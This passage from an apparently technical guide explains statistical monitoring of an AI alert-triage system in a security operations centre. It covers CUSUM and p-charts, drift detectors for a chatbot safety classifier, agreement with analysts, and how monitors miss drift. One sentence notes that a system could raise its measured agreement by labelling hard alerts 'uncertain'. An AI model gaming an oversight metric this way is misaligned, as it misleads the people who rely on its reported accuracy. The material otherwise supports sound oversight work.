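Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion. It shows up most clearly in large samples, where the formula gives very narrow limits. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* illustrates it with twenty weeks of data on emergency departments in England's National Health Service, which saw about 95% of patients within four hours. With roughly 280,000 visits a week, the ordinary limits are only about 0.12 percentage points on either side of the average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them, too many for the chart to help anyone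 find the unusual weeks.

The chapter recommends a correction by the statistician David Laney, known as the P′ chart ("P prime"), which estimates the real variation from the differences between successive weeks:

1. Convert each week's rate into a standardised value, zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄) ÷ σᵢ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation from the ordinary formula.
2. Take the absolute difference between each week's z and the previous week's.
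3. Average these differences and divide by 1.128, which is the average difference between two independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The result is σz.
4. Set the limits at p̄ ± 3 × σᵢ × σz.

For the emergency departments, σz is about 11. The corrected limits are about 1.3 points on either side of the average, and all twenty weeks fall within them.

Suppose the SOC's escalation rates over eight quiet weeks were 5.8%, 5.1%, 5.7%, 6.1%, 6.7%, 6.3%, 5.6% and 5.9%. Two of these weeks fall outside the ordinary limits. The average difference between neighbouring weeks is 0.53 points, which gives a σz of about 2.0 and a real standard deviation of about 0.47 points. The corrected limits are 4.5% and 7.3%. In practice, a SOC should use more than eight weeks, because a σz based on seven differences is uncertain.

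A SOC can also remove much of the overdispersion before charting the escalation rate by counting one decision for each group of related alerts, such as all alerts from the same rule about the same account on the same day. It should still check σz, since the groups can be related to each other.

Wider limits reduce false alarms but hide more real changes. If the SOC's system missed every threat in a week, the escalation rate would be 4.95%. That is outside the ordinary limits but inside the corrected ones, so a chart using the corrected limits would not flag that week.

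### Adding up small deviations

A p-chart tests each week separately. A rate that settles at 6.5% would stay within the corrected limits in most weeks, even though a long run of such weeks is strong evidence of a shift. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the deviations across weeks. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a software manual, explains that each point on a CUSUM chart uses all samples so far, which makes the chart more efficient at detecting shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations.

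A SOC needs two sums, one for each direction, as JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* describes:

Uₜ = max(0, Uₜ₋₁ + (pₜ − p₀) − k)

Lₜ = max(0, Lₜ₋₁ + (p₀ − pₜ) − k)

Here pₜ is this week's escalation rate, p₀ is the baseline, and both sums start at zero. U grows when the system escalates more than usual, and L grows when it escalates less. Subtracting the allowance k each week keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, and the max keeps either sum from falling below zero. The SOC investigates when either sum exceeds a threshold h.

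k is commonly set to half a standard deviation and h to four or five. With the SOC's standard deviation of 0.47 points, k is 0.235 and an h of five standard deviations is 2.35. If the rate settles at 6.5%, U grows by an average of 0.6 − 0.235 = 0.365 each week, and at that pace it passes 2.35 in the seventh week. The corrected p-chart would take about 24 weeks on average to flag the same shift. The last week in which U was zero roughly dates the start of the change, and the SOC can compare that date with its release records.

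### False alarms and delay

A lower threshold h catches shifts sooner but produces more false alarms. The usual measure of both is the average run length, which JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* defines as the average number of samples before the chart signals. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. The table applies standard values to the SOC's standard deviation of 0.47 points. These values assume that weekly rates are independent and normally distributed.

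| Lasting escalation rate | Shift in standard deviations | Corrected p-chart | CUSUM, h = 4 standard deviations | CUSUM, h = 5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% (no change) | 0 | 370 weeks | 168 weeks | 465 weeks |
| 6.1% | 0.5 | 155 weeks | 27 weeks | 38 weeks |
| 6.4% | 1 | 44 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 6.8% | 2 | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 7.3% | 3 | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |

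The CUSUM detects small shifts much faster but has no advantage for large ones, so a SOC has reason to run both. Raising h from four to five standard deviations makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays the detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only two weeks. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) explains why this trade-off is so favourable. The expected delay is roughly h divided by the difference between the shift and k, so it grows in proportion to h, whereas the expected time between false alarms grows exponentially.

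Even so, very small shifts are slow to detect at any threshold. A rate of 6.1% would take more than six months to detect with either setting. Checking daily instead of weekly speeds up detection of large shifts, but for small ones the delay depends mostly on how many alerts the SOC has seen since the change.

### Setting thresholds from a quiet period

Standard tables of thresholds are unreliable when alerts come in bursts or their volume varies. A SOC can instead simulate the chart on its own history and choose the threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, did this for a safety classifier, a model that blocks harmful exchanges between users and a chatbot. They estimated the probability that each verdict was correct and ran one-sided CUSUMs on how often that estimate was low, separately for "safe" and "unsafe"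 verdicts.

To set the thresholds, they simulated 4,000 streams of 19,000 items each from the first 2,000 items of the stream, a period known to contain no drift. To allow for error in the baseline rates, they drew 400 plausible values of those rates and ran ten of the simulated streams for each. They accepted a set of thresholds only if, for at least 70% of the 400 values, none of the ten streams produced a false alarm.

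On drift-free test traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs, well within the 30% allowance, though all 90 runs were variations on one stream. In tests that injected new kinds of harmful content at a slowly rising rate, it raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new content had reached 11.5% of traffic. A rival monitor that compared the distribution of the classifier's scores was slower but raised fewer false alarms. It detected all 100 injections, typically at 13.4% of traffic, and raised no false alarms in 90 drift-free runs.

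A SOC could apply the same procedure to its escalation rate. It would pick a period without known changes and build many simulated half-years from whole days drawn at random, which keeps bursts of alerts together. It would then run both CUSUMs on each half-year and choose the lowest h that keeps the share with a false alarm acceptably small. Replaying the same set of alerts at the start and end of the period helps confirm that the system itself was stable.

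Allowing for error in the baseline matters because a CUSUM adds that error again every week. A baseline of 5.9% estimated from 2,000 alerts has a standard error of about 0.5 points even without bursts, more than twice the allowance k used above. If the true rate were 6.4%, the chart would eventually signal a shift that never happened. Sandoval and Topcu saw a similar failure in a third monitor, which counted low-confidence items. These items made up 6.1% of the calibration data and 7.3% of later traffic that also contained no drift, and the monitor raised a false alarm in all 90 runs.

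### Separating the alert mix from the system's behaviour

Once a chart has signalled, the SOC needs to know whether the system has started treating alerts differently or is receiving different alerts. Suppose the system escalates 15% of type A alerts and 3% of type B alerts. If a quarter of alerts are type A, the overall rate is 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 3% = 6%. If a new detection rule raises type A's share to half, the overall rate rises to 9%, even though the system treats each type as before.

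Let wᵢ be the share of alerts that belong to type i and rᵢ the escalation rate for that type, with a prime mark for the later period. The change in the overall rate is then exactly the sum of two parts:

mix effect = Σ (wᵢ′ − wᵢ) × (rᵢ + rᵢ′) ÷ 2

within-type effect = Σ (rᵢ′ − rᵢ) × (wᵢ + wᵢ′) ÷ 2

The mix effect is each type's change in share times its average escalation rate over the two periods, summed over all types. The within-type effect is each type's change in escalation rate times its average share, summed the same way. The table applies the formulas to the example and to a case where the system also becomes more permissive on type A.

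| | Baseline | New mix, same rates | New mix, fewer type A escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of type A | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Escalation rate, type A | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| Escalation rate, type B | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Overall escalation rate | 6% | 9% | 6% |
| Mix effect | – | +3 points | +2.25 points |
| Within-type effect | – | 0 | −2.25 points |
| Overall rate at the baseline mix | 6% | 6% | 4.5% |

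In the last column, the system has cut its escalations of type A alerts by two fifths, but the overall rate hasn't changed. A chart of the overall rate couldn't reveal this, whatever limits the SOC set. The adjusted rate in the bottom row can. It combines each type's current escalation rate with its baseline share of alerts, so it changes only when the escalation rate within a type changes. A SOC can plot this adjusted rate next to the raw one.

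Alerts from a new detection rule have no earlier escalation rate, so their effect on the overall rate needs a separate term. If the baseline rate is 6% and a new rule produces 10% of alerts, of which the system escalates 1%, the rule changes the overall rate by 0.10 × (1% − 6%), or −0.5 percentage points.

The alert types must also be narrow, because if "malware alert" covers both blocked downloads and running programs, a shift in their mix will look like a within-type change. Even a real within-type change may come from the alerts rather than the triage system, since an attack wave raises the share of threats within a type. A replay can help tell whether the alerts or the system changed.

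### Charts for each alert type and customer

A shift may affect only one alert type, or only one customer of a security provider that serves many, so separate charts for each can show shifts that the overall chart would miss. If type B makes up 75% of alerts and its escalation rate drops from 3% to 2%, the overall rate falls by 0.75 points, which is well within the corrected limits. On a chart for type B alone, with 7,500 alerts a week, the drop is about five times the standard deviation given by the ordinary formula.

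Each group also needs enough alerts, particularly to detect a permissive shift. The lower limit of a p-chart is above zero only if the number of alerts per period exceeds 9 × (1 − p̄) ÷ p̄, or more if the alerts are overdispersed. That threshold is 51 alerts at an escalation rate of 15%, 291 at 3%, and 891 at 1%. At or below these numbers, the system could close every alert of that type and never cross the limit. For small groups, a SOC can plot monthly instead of weekly rates, or rely on the downward CUSUM.

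More charts also mean more false alarms. One chart with three-sigma limits gives a false alarm in about 0.27% of weeks. Ten alert types for each of 50 customers make 500 charts, which would give more than one false alarm a week. Charting types and customers separately, rather than every combination, reduces the number of charts to 60 and the false alarms to about one every six weeks. The SOC could then widen the limits to about four standard deviations, which would lower the combined false alarm rate to roughly that of a single three-sigma chart.

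Unlike chance, a change in the model or prompt tends to move many charts together. If ten independent charts each rise by 1.5 standard deviations in the same week, none crosses its limit, but their combined deviation is about 4.7 standard deviations. The adjusted overall rate pools these movements, so it makes sense to run a pair of CUSUMs on it to catch small shifts across the whole system, and to use p-charts with wider limits for the separate alert types and the larger customers.

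Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. Even a single three-sigma chart, checked weekly, has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) discusses methods that control this, such as confidence sequences, whose error guarantee holds however often someone looks at the data and whenever they decide to stop. The paper used fixed thresholds in its own tests and left these methods to future work.

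### Monitoring scores instead of verdicts

If the system gives each alert a numeric score, the SOC can watch the whole distribution of scores rather than only the share above the threshold. Banks commonly do this with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the scores into bands and compare the share of cases in each band in the baseline period (bᵢ) with the current share (cᵢ):

PSI = Σ (cᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(cᵢ ÷ bᵢ)

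The index is 0 when the distributions are identical, and practitioners commonly treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift. Solozobov notes that this threshold has no theoretical basis and no known error rate.

PSI can work poorly for triage, as the worked example shows. If the SOC uses only two bands, escalated and closed, the aggressive shift gives a PSI of about 0.01 and the permissive shift about 0.05. Both are far below the 0.2 threshold, even though the permissive shift more than triples the number of missed threats. Escalations are such a small share of alerts that even a large proportional change in them barely affects the index. More bands would make it more sensitive, but the SOC would still have to set its own threshold using data from a quiet period.

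With large samples, formal significance tests can detect differences too small to matter. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites Eck and colleagues' work on deployed supply-chain models, which found that every test they ran was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

Confidence-based performance estimation tries to estimate the errors themselves. If scores are calibrated, the average threat probability among closed alerts equals the share of them that are threats. In the worked example's baseline week, the system closes 9,410 alerts. If their average threat probability is 0.053%, the SOC can estimate, without reviewing any alerts, that the system missed about five threats.

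Sandoval and Topcu prove the underlying identity and stress that it requires scores calibrated to current traffic. Drift can break that calibration. If attackers adopt a technique that the system confidently mistakes for routine administration, the scores of those alerts stay low and the estimate stays near five while the real number of missed threats rises. Solozobov describes the same circularity in fraud detection, where such estimates typically become too optimistic just when a bank's fraud team most needs them. The estimate is useful for spotting changes that the system is unsure about, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the miss rate is stable.

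### Changes that leave the rate untouched

The most serious limit of monitoring without labels is that it can miss concept drift, in which the same evidence comes to mean something different. Suppose attackers begin to use a remote-support tool that administrators also use. The alerts look the same as before, and the few extra ones hardly affect the volume. The system keeps closing them, so more of its closures are wrong, but the escalation rate stays the same.

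*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) tested this situation with simulated data modelled on a survey about mental health in technology companies. A classifier predicted whether a respondent had sought treatment. The researchers gradually weakened the link between reporting that mental health interferes with work and seeking treatment, while keeping the distribution of the classifier's input survey answers the same. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

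They ran two kinds of monitor on individual answers and one on how the answers varied together, and none gave a reliable signal. One monitor crossed its alert threshold at 14 of the 21 steps, but every alert was false because the inputs never changed. It used the largest deviation among 22 survey questions at each step, so chance alone could produce frequent alerts. A chart of the classifier's positive predictions would have done no better, because a fixed classifier that receives the same distribution of inputs produces the same distribution of outputs, however many of them are wrong.

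Solozobov's two papers found the same limit in financial data. The first used about 590,000 card transactions and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days in confirming fraud. The monitors detected every injected shift that changed the transactions' features and none that changed only which transactions were fraudulent. The second used 1.37 million loans over 11 years. Shifts in the loans' features raised the PSI of the most affected feature by as much as 1.84, while a change in outcomes alone left every monitor's output unchanged. This result was inevitable because the monitors don't use outcomes as input, and a better algorithm using the same inputs would have the same limit.

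Comparing models can partly overcome this limit. Solozobov lists disagreement between models among seven kinds of indirect signal, and says it can reveal concept drift provided the models don't all degrade in the same way. A SOC could run a second, different model on a sample of live alerts and chart how often the two models' verdicts differ. Neither of Solozobov's papers tested this signal.

Otherwise, only labels can reveal such a change, and they have to arrive in time. In the survey simulation, a monitor that received the correct answers immediately first signalled at step 6 of 20. With a week's delay it first signalled at step 10, and with a month's delay it never signalled in the roughly 33 days simulated. In a SOC, closed alerts get no label unless someone reviews them.

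### Systems and baselines that adapt

Even when labels arrive promptly, a monitor may miss drift if the system continuously learns from them. Minato and colleagues paired several classifiers with CUSUM-type monitors that tracked the classifiers' errors. Most of their data streams were simulated, some with statistical properties of financial markets. The monitor detected 932 of 1,080 shifts when the classifier was a single decision tree with no built-in response to drift, but none when it was an adaptive random forest, a group of trees that keeps learning and replaces outdated trees.

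The adaptive forest corrected itself so quickly that its errors subsided before the CUSUM reached its threshold. Larger shifts were sometimes harder to detect than moderate ones. In one series, the CUSUM caught 92% of shifts that initially raised the error rate by 33 percentage points but only 4% of those that raised it by 50, because the forest adapted faster to the larger shifts. A monitor that compared recent errors with earlier ones, instead of accumulating them, caught 1,063 of the 1,080 shifts.

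A triage system that updates itself from analysts' verdicts could hide a change in attacks in the same way, so the team would never learn that the system's behaviour had changed or that it had made a burst of mistakes while adapting. Tracking the escalation rate may help, because if the system adapts by escalating more or less often, the rate stays at its new level after the errors subside.

An adaptive baseline creates the same blind spot in the rate itself. Suppose a SOC compares each week with the average of the previous eight, and the escalation rate rises by 0.1 points a week. The current rate is then always 0.45 points above the average, far inside the corrected limits. After six months, the rate has climbed from 5.9% to 8.5% without an alarm. With a fixed baseline and no random variation, the same rise would trigger the CUSUM in week 9 and the p-chart in week 15.

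But a fixed baseline can become outdated. In Solozobov's loan data, ordinary changes over the years eventually triggered every monitor, which left the combined alarm score at its maximum, so an injected shift couldn't raise it. Sandoval and Topcu instead updated their baseline after each repair to include the harmful content that had caused the alarm. In two of five such sequences, earlier attacks came to make up 43% and 54% of the baseline traffic, and a later kind of harmful content raised no alarm. A SOC should therefore keep its baseline fixed between deliberate resets, record the reason for each reset, and leave known attack waves out of the new baseline.

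## Comparing the system's verdicts with analysts' verdicts

A chart of the escalation rate can show that something has changed, but not whether the new decisions are worse. To judge that, a SOC needs a second verdict on the same alerts, and its analysts already produce many such verdicts. When an analyst and the system disagree about an alert, their verdicts show whether the system was more or less ready to escalate it than the analyst.

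The calculations below use the worked example again and assume that the analysts judge every alert correctly. Real analysts make mistakes and rarely look at alerts that the system has closed, so in a real comparison some of their verdicts are wrong and most verdicts on closed alerts are missing.

### The two-by-two table

In the baseline week, the system and the analysts reach these verdicts on the same 10,000 alerts:

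| | Analyst escalates | Analyst closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System escalates | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| System closes | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Agreement is the share of alerts on which the two verdicts match, which here is (95 + 9,405) ÷ 10,000, or 95%. The disagreements are 495 over-escalations, which the system escalated and the analyst closed, and 5 over-closures, which the system closed and the analyst escalated.

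The override rate is the share of the system's verdicts that analysts reverse. If analysts decide every alert, it equals 100% minus the agreement rate. In most SOCs, analysts mainly see escalations, so the override rate a team can calculate from its case records is the share of escalations that analysts close. In this week, that was 495 ÷ 590 = 84%.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects agreement for matches that would occur by chance:

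κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the system and the analysts would agree if each kept their own escalation rate but picked alerts at random. The system escalates 5.9% of alerts and the analysts 1%, so both would escalate 0.059 × 0.01 of the alerts and both would close 0.941 × 0.99 of them, for a chance agreement of 93.2%. The observed agreement of 95% is only slightly higher, and kappa is about 0.26, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

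The same calculations for all four states of the worked example give:

| State | Agreement | Kappa | Escalations overridden | Over-escalations | Over-closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.0% | 0.26 | 84% | 495 | 5 |
| Aggressive shift | 92.1% | 0.18 | 89% | 792 | 3 |
| Permissive shift | 98.8% | 0.58 | 54% | 99 | 17 |
| Attack wave | 95.0% | 0.58 | 56% | 480 | 20 |

After the permissive shift, the system misses 17 threats a week instead of 5. Yet agreement is higher, kappa has more than doubled, and analysts override far fewer escalations, so a manager who saw only these three figures would conclude that the system had improved.

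Kappa also rises to 0.58 in the attack wave, even though the system hasn't changed, because chance agreement depends on how common threats are. Similar levels of agreement can therefore give very different kappas. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a field study of a university SOC (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two researchers independently coded the same case records. They agreed on 99.2% of 2,340 yes-or-no decisions, with a kappa of 0.965, which implies a chance agreement of about 78%. The permissive week has nearly the same agreement, but its chance agreement is 97%, so its kappa is only 0.58.

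Dividing each kind of disagreement by the number of alerts that analysts closed or escalated, respectively, removes most of this dependence. The over-escalation rate is the share of analyst-closed alerts that the system escalated, and the over-closure rate is the share of analyst-escalated alerts that the system closed. If the analysts are right, these are the false escalation rate and the miss rate. Both are 5% at baseline and remain 5% in the attack wave (480 of 9,600 and 20 of 400). After the permissive shift, the over-escalation rate is 1% and the over-closure rate is 17%.

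### Why direction measures aggressiveness

If a system starts escalating on less evidence and nothing else about it changes, every verdict that changes goes from "close" to "escalate". Each change adds an over-escalation if the analyst closed the alert, or removes an over-closure if the analyst escalated it. A system that becomes more aggressive therefore makes more over-escalations and fewer over-closures, and one that becomes more permissive does the reverse. A loss of ability tends to increase both kinds of error.

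Total agreement depends on the sum of over-escalations and over-closures, so the more common of the two dominates it. In the worked example, the permissive shift removes 396 over-escalations and adds 12 over-closures, so agreement rises by 3.8 percentage points. Subtracting over-closures from over-escalations is more informative. This difference always equals the system's escalations minus the analysts' escalations, because the alerts that both escalate cancel out. It is 490 at baseline, 789 after the aggressive shift and 82 after the permissive one.

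On real alerts, too, a SOC that ranks systems by their agreement with analysts can choose one that wrongly closes more threats. Chen and colleagues took their labels from analysts' everyday decisions to dismiss or escalate, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with analysts. On 150 later alerts about the theft of password hashes, GEPA, a general method for improving prompts automatically, agreed with the analysts on 87.3% but caught only 49% of the threats. *REFINE* agreed on 53.7% and caught all the threats. GEPA averaged about 9 over-escalations and 10 over-closures, while *REFINE* averaged about 69 over-escalations and no over-closures.

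A smaller gap of the same kind affected the choice of model for AACT, the triage system at the security company Sophos. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) explains that the system predicts whether an analyst would put an alert into an investigation. A random forest matched the analysts on 87.7% of alerts and found 75.0% of those they investigated. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, matched them on 87.0% and found 78.2%. The team chose gradient boosting because missed threats cost the business more than false alarms.

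The same problem weakens a monitoring rule in *REFINE*. Chen and colleagues propose two triggers for revising the agent's instructions after deployment. The first is any missed threat found in a sample of closed alerts. The second, meant as an earlier warning, is a statistically significant fall in accuracy on live alerts. A permissive shift like the one in the worked example raises accuracy, so it would never set off the second trigger, and the SOC would depend entirely on the sample. Tracking the two disagreement rates separately would fix this, provided that analysts review enough closed alerts to estimate the over-closure rate.

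### Testing whether a difference is real

McNemar's test, introduced earlier for comparing two versions of a system on a replay set, also works for a system and its analysts. It uses only the disagreements:

z = (over-escalations − over-closures) ÷ √(over-escalations + over-closures)

If the system and the analysts were equally ready to escalate, z would usually lie between −2 and 2. At baseline, z is 490 ÷ √500, or about 21.9.

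This formula is only approximate when there are few disagreements. The traditional alternative is an exact test based on the binomial distribution, but Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found it too cautious. They calculated each version's false alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal level of 5%, the exact test's rate averaged 2% and never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. For 9 over-escalations and 2 over-closures, the exact test gives a p-value of 6.5% and the mid-p version gives 3.9%.

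The test shows whether the system is more or less aggressive than the analysts within a single period, but not whether it has drifted. After the permissive shift, z is still 82 ÷ √116, or about 7.6, so in both weeks the test shows only that the system escalates more readily than the analysts. Many SOCs want that, because a miss does more harm than a false escalation. For them, such a result is no reason for concern, but a z near zero could be.

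To detect drift, a SOC has to compare each disagreement rate with its own earlier value. McNemar's test doesn't apply here, because the two periods contain different alerts. The usual test for two separate proportions does:

z = (r₂ − r₁) ÷ √(r × (1 − r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rates in the two periods, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of alerts used to calculate them, and r is the rate in both periods combined. For the permissive shift, the over-escalation rate falls from 5% to 1% of 9,900 alerts, which gives a z of about −16. The over-closure rate rises from 5 in 100 to 17 in 100, which gives a z of 2.7. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with so few cases, gives a probability of about 1%.

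The over-closure rate is much harder to measure because it is calculated from so few alerts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, a SOC needs about 435 analyst-escalated alerts in each period, which take more than four weeks to collect in the worked example. If alerts arrive in bursts, it needs more, and it should count one decision per group of related alerts, as with the escalation rate.

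### Time windows

Analysts' verdicts arrive after a delay that varies by alert. Turcotte and colleagues report that analysts at Sophos usually decide whether to put an alert into an investigation between 1 and 16 minutes after it arrives. Alerts they leave out are labeled "benign" immediately, while those they investigate generally get a final label only after review and repair of any damage.

A SOC that compiles its table from final labels too early will therefore have most of the analysts' closures but only some of their confirmed threats. Suppose that 45 of the 95 correctly escalated threats are still under investigation at the end of the baseline week. The table then contains 545 labelled escalations, of which analysts overrode 495. The override rate is 91% instead of 84%, so the system appears to have become more aggressive, but the rate falls to 84% once the investigations end.

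The SOC should assign each alert to the week in which the system decided it, not the week in which the analyst did, and should wait a fixed time for analysts' verdicts before calculating that week's figures. It can also compare the system's decision with the analyst's initial decision, which is available within minutes, and use the final label only to judge which of them was right. A window shouldn't span a known change of model or prompt, because its figures would average the old behaviour with the new.

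### Breakdown by alert type

A system can be too aggressive on one type of alert and too permissive on another, and the totals may not show either problem. Begimher and colleagues tested an agent on simulated cloud incidents and reported both error rates by type. On password-guessing attacks, the agent missed 0.7% of threats and wrongly flagged 39% of harmless cases. On misconfigurations, it missed 6.0% and wrongly flagged 17%. By the formulas given earlier, it distinguished threats from harmless cases about equally well on the two types (d′ of about 2.7 and 2.5), but it was much readier to escalate the password cases (c of about −1.1, against −0.3). If a SOC made this agent less aggressive on all alerts to reduce false escalations of password alerts, the agent would probably also miss more misconfigurations.

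Narrow alert types usually contain too few threats to measure an over-closure rate. Turcotte and colleagues sorted six months of alerts into 4,002 categories. Analysts had investigated 161,886 of the alerts, an average of about 40 per category, and a few common categories probably account for many of them. Detecting a rise in the over-closure rate from 5% to 10% takes about 435 analyst-escalated alerts per period, and most categories would never have that many. A SOC can group the categories into perhaps a dozen families to calculate rates, and read each over-closure individually, since there will be few of them.

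### A field study in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of an AI system's verdicts with those of working analysts. Two doctoral researchers worked as analysts in a large university's SOC for about fourteen months and built an agent there, the SOC AI Companion. It investigates an alert with the SOC's search tools and drafts the closing report, including a verdict and a recommendation. In the last four of those months, experienced analysts could use it on live alerts. The study covers the 108 tickets that six of these analysts ran through the agent up to the end of July 2026.

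The analysts reused all or part of the system's draft on 98 tickets (91%), but kept its verdict on only 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). On the 34 tickets where they did not keep the recommendation, they deleted the proposed action and recommended none, but usually kept most of the investigation. A SOC that measured acceptance by how much of the draft analysts kept would therefore overestimate how often they agreed with the system.

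The published counts give this table of verdicts:

| System's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 13 | 24 | 108 |

The verdicts conflicted outright on seven tickets, and in each case the system's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". The researchers judged only one of the seven a clear error by the system. That alert's reference links included the fingerprint of a known malware sample, and the system reported the sample as if it had been found on the university's computer. Either verdict was defensible on the other six. Five of those depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when a rule had matched the traffic as malicious. In four of the five, the firewall had already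 blocked the traffic, and the analysts considered that enough to call the alert benign.

Most of the disagreement concerned alerts that the system called uncertain. Analysts closed 26 of these 40 as benign, and 15 of the 26 came from a single rule, which fires on web addresses typical of Cloudflare tunnels. Attackers use these tunnels to hide their traffic, but the tunnels are also ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the system had no tool for finding it out. If it had called those 15 alerts benign, verdict agreement would have risen from 67% to 81%, so one missing piece of local knowledge can change the overall figure considerably.

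How a SOC counts "uncertain" matters even more. The same 108 tickets give the following results under four different rules:

| Treatment of "uncertain" | Tickets | Agreement | Kappa | System more severe | Analyst more severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a separate verdict | 108 | 67% | 0.50 | 34 | 2 |
| As an escalation | 108 | 69% | 0.44 | 33 | 0 |
| As a closure | 108 | 91% | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
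| Left out if either side was uncertain | 67 | 90% | 0.78 | 7 | 0 |

Agreement ranges from 67% to 91% depending on the rule, but under every rule the system rated these alerts as more serious than the analysts did. If uncertain alerts go to a person, counting them as escalations best reflects what happens to them. A SOC should keep to whichever rule it chooses. It should also chart the share of uncertain verdicts, because under the last rule a system could raise its agreement by marking difficult alerts as uncertain.

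These figures don't establish how accurate the system was, or whether it drifted. The analysts read its draft before deciding, which may have influenced them. They also chose which tickets to give it, and may have preferred those they expected it to handle well. Three of the six analysts supplied 100 of the 108 tickets. No analyst reversed any of the 38 benign verdicts, which is encouraging. But even with independent reviewers and a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true reversal rate of almost 8%.

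The system also changed during the study. The researchers added screenshots of the evidence in late May and a second default prompt in mid-July. The model changed too, and 55 of the tickets used prompts that analysts had written themselves. The share of the SOC's tickets that went through the system grew from almost none in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four. Because early and late tickets differ in model, prompt, evidence and selection, a trend in the system's agreement with analysts would have no clear cause. A SOC can avoid this problem by recording the model and prompt version with every verdict and sending the system a random share of alerts.

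### CrowdStrike's figure of 98%

The best-known figure for agreement in commercial AI triage comes from a vendor, CrowdStrike (2025), whose press release for Charlotte AI Detection Triage gave the tool's accuracy as over 98%. A footnote defines accuracy as a measure of how often the tool's decisions match those of Falcon Complete, the company's own team of analysts, who monitor customers' systems. A CrowdStrike (2025) blog post from the same day calls the figure an agreement rate and describes the tool's task as triaging endpoint detections. Neither source gives the number of alerts, the share that were threats, the period covered or the direction of the disagreements.

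The published 98% agreement may reflect excellent triage, but readers can't tell much about missed attacks without knowing the share of threats. On 10,000 alerts, 98% agreement leaves 200 disagreements. If the analysts escalated 100 alerts, the tool could have caught every threat and over-escalated 200 harmless alerts, or missed all 100 threats and over-escalated 100 harmless alerts. A tool that closed every alert would have a higher agreement rate, 99%. If the analysts escalated 2,000 alerts, the tool could have missed at most 10% of the threats, and if they escalated 5,000, at most 4%.

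To interpret the 98% agreement rate, a reader would need the full two-by-two table of the tool's and analysts' verdicts, or at least the number of alerts, the share that analysts escalated and both disagreement rates. The tool also produces a confidence score, so the reader would need to know whether the 98% covers every alert or only those on which the tool was confident. A breakdown by alert type would show whether easy, common alerts account for most of the matches.

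The analysts' verdicts also need to be independent of the tool. According to the press release, CrowdStrike built the tool on years of Falcon Complete's triage decisions, so the same team supplied both the training data and the verdicts used to test the tool. High agreement then shows that the tool imitates the team well, including any mistakes the team makes regularly. The test would be more convincing if the alerts were newer than the training data and the analysts had decided them without seeing the tool's verdicts, but the company doesn't say whether either was true.

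A vendor can publish more, as Sophos did for AACT. Turcotte and colleagues report that the system closed 61% of alerts over six months and had a miss rate of 1.36%, which they estimated by sending analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed. The miss rate covers alerts the system wrongly closed, not those it wrongly escalated.

A single figure also can't show whether agreement has lasted. CrowdStrike repeats the 98% with the same footnote in a later, undated article. The article also warns that an agent's accuracy "will drift" without continuing evaluation, and says that Falcon Complete's analysts continuously score the tool's decisions. The company therefore appears to collect the data it would need to publish both disagreement rates month by month. Monthly rates would be useful because performance can fall quickly. In the experiment by CrowdStrike's Khanna and colleagues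 on a different triage system, it fell within a week.

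## Checking the alerts the system closed

Disagreement rates can reveal a permissive shift only if analysts also judge alerts that the system closed. A SOC has to arrange these reviews deliberately, and must design them carefully because threats are so rare among closed alerts.

### How a permissive shift hides its own errors

Statisticians speak of selective labels when a decision determines whether anyone finds out if it was right. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a company that made small loans. The company learned whether an applicant would repay only if a loan officer approved the application. It could therefore test an AI system where the system was stricter than the officers, but not where it was more lenient.

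In triage, an escalation works like an approved loan, because it leads to an investigation and a verdict. The worked example then looks like this:

| | Baseline | Permissive shift | Known without reviewing closed alerts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats escalated | 95 | 83 | Yes |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 495 | 99 | Yes |
| Threats closed | 5 | 17 | No |
| Harmless alerts closed | 9,405 | 9,801 | No |

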